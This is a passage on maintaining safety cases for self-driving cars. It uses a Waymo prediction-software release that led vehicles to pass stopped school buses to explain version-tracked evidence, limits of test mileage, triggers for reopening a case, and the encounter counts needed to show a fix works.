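Waymo's August 2025 release invalidated earlier test evidence by changing the prediction software while leaving the rule about obstructing priority vehicles unchanged. The old software rarely or never reported that the car was obstructing a stopped school bus, so engineers could have tested the rule for years without finding a problem. The new software did report this, and the rule then produced a dangerous action. The earlier tests were correct, but only for the rule combined with the old software.

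A safety case should list, for each piece of evidence, the versions of the components that could affect the result. When the prediction software changes, the developer can then find every claim that depends on it, including claims about planning. The same applies to a new camera, a new confidence threshold or a different wording of the question to remote workers. After retraining a detector, the developer should recheck the groups on which it performs worst, because a better average can hide a new weakness, as happened with SMIRK's anomaly detector and the construction worker.

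More test driving alone would not have reliably caught the August fault. NHTSA put Waymo's driving at about two million miles a week, so the fleet covered roughly 18 million miles in the nine weeks or so when the faulty release was in wide use. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, or about 0.7 per million miles. At that rate, a million miles of testing before release would have had about a 50% chance of producing no citations. A few hundred staged or simulated stops behind and opposite school buses, with the bus waiting for different lengths of time, would have been a far better test.

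### When to reopen the case

The developer should reopen the safety case when any of the following happens:

1. An event contradicts a claim, even if nobody is hurt.
2. An assumption proves false, such as that remote workers identify school buses correctly.
3. A component, map source or operating procedure changes.
4. The ODD grows, for example from city streets to freeways, or the roads within it change.
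5. Someone publishes an attack that works on a similar network.
6. The rate of a recorded error passes a limit that the developer set before release.

The developer first restricts the ODD while engineers look for the cause, as Waymo did with freeways in April and May. It then has to search for other claims that depend on the same false assumption. After the school-bus recall, a reviewer should have asked where else the software might prioritize clearing the way over staying still, such as when the vehicle is in front of a fire engine at a crossing full of people.

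To show that a fix works, the developer has to count encounters of the kind the faulty version got wrong. Suppose that version passed 1 in 500 stopped school buses, and the developer claims the new version passes fewer than 1 in 5,000. By the zero-failure formula, supporting that claim takes about 15,000 encounters with stopped buses without a failure. A fleet that meets 300 a day would need 50 school days, and any change to the relevant software during that time would restart the count. Until the count is complete, the developer can keep the cars away from school routes when buses are running, as Austin's school district asked Waymo to do.
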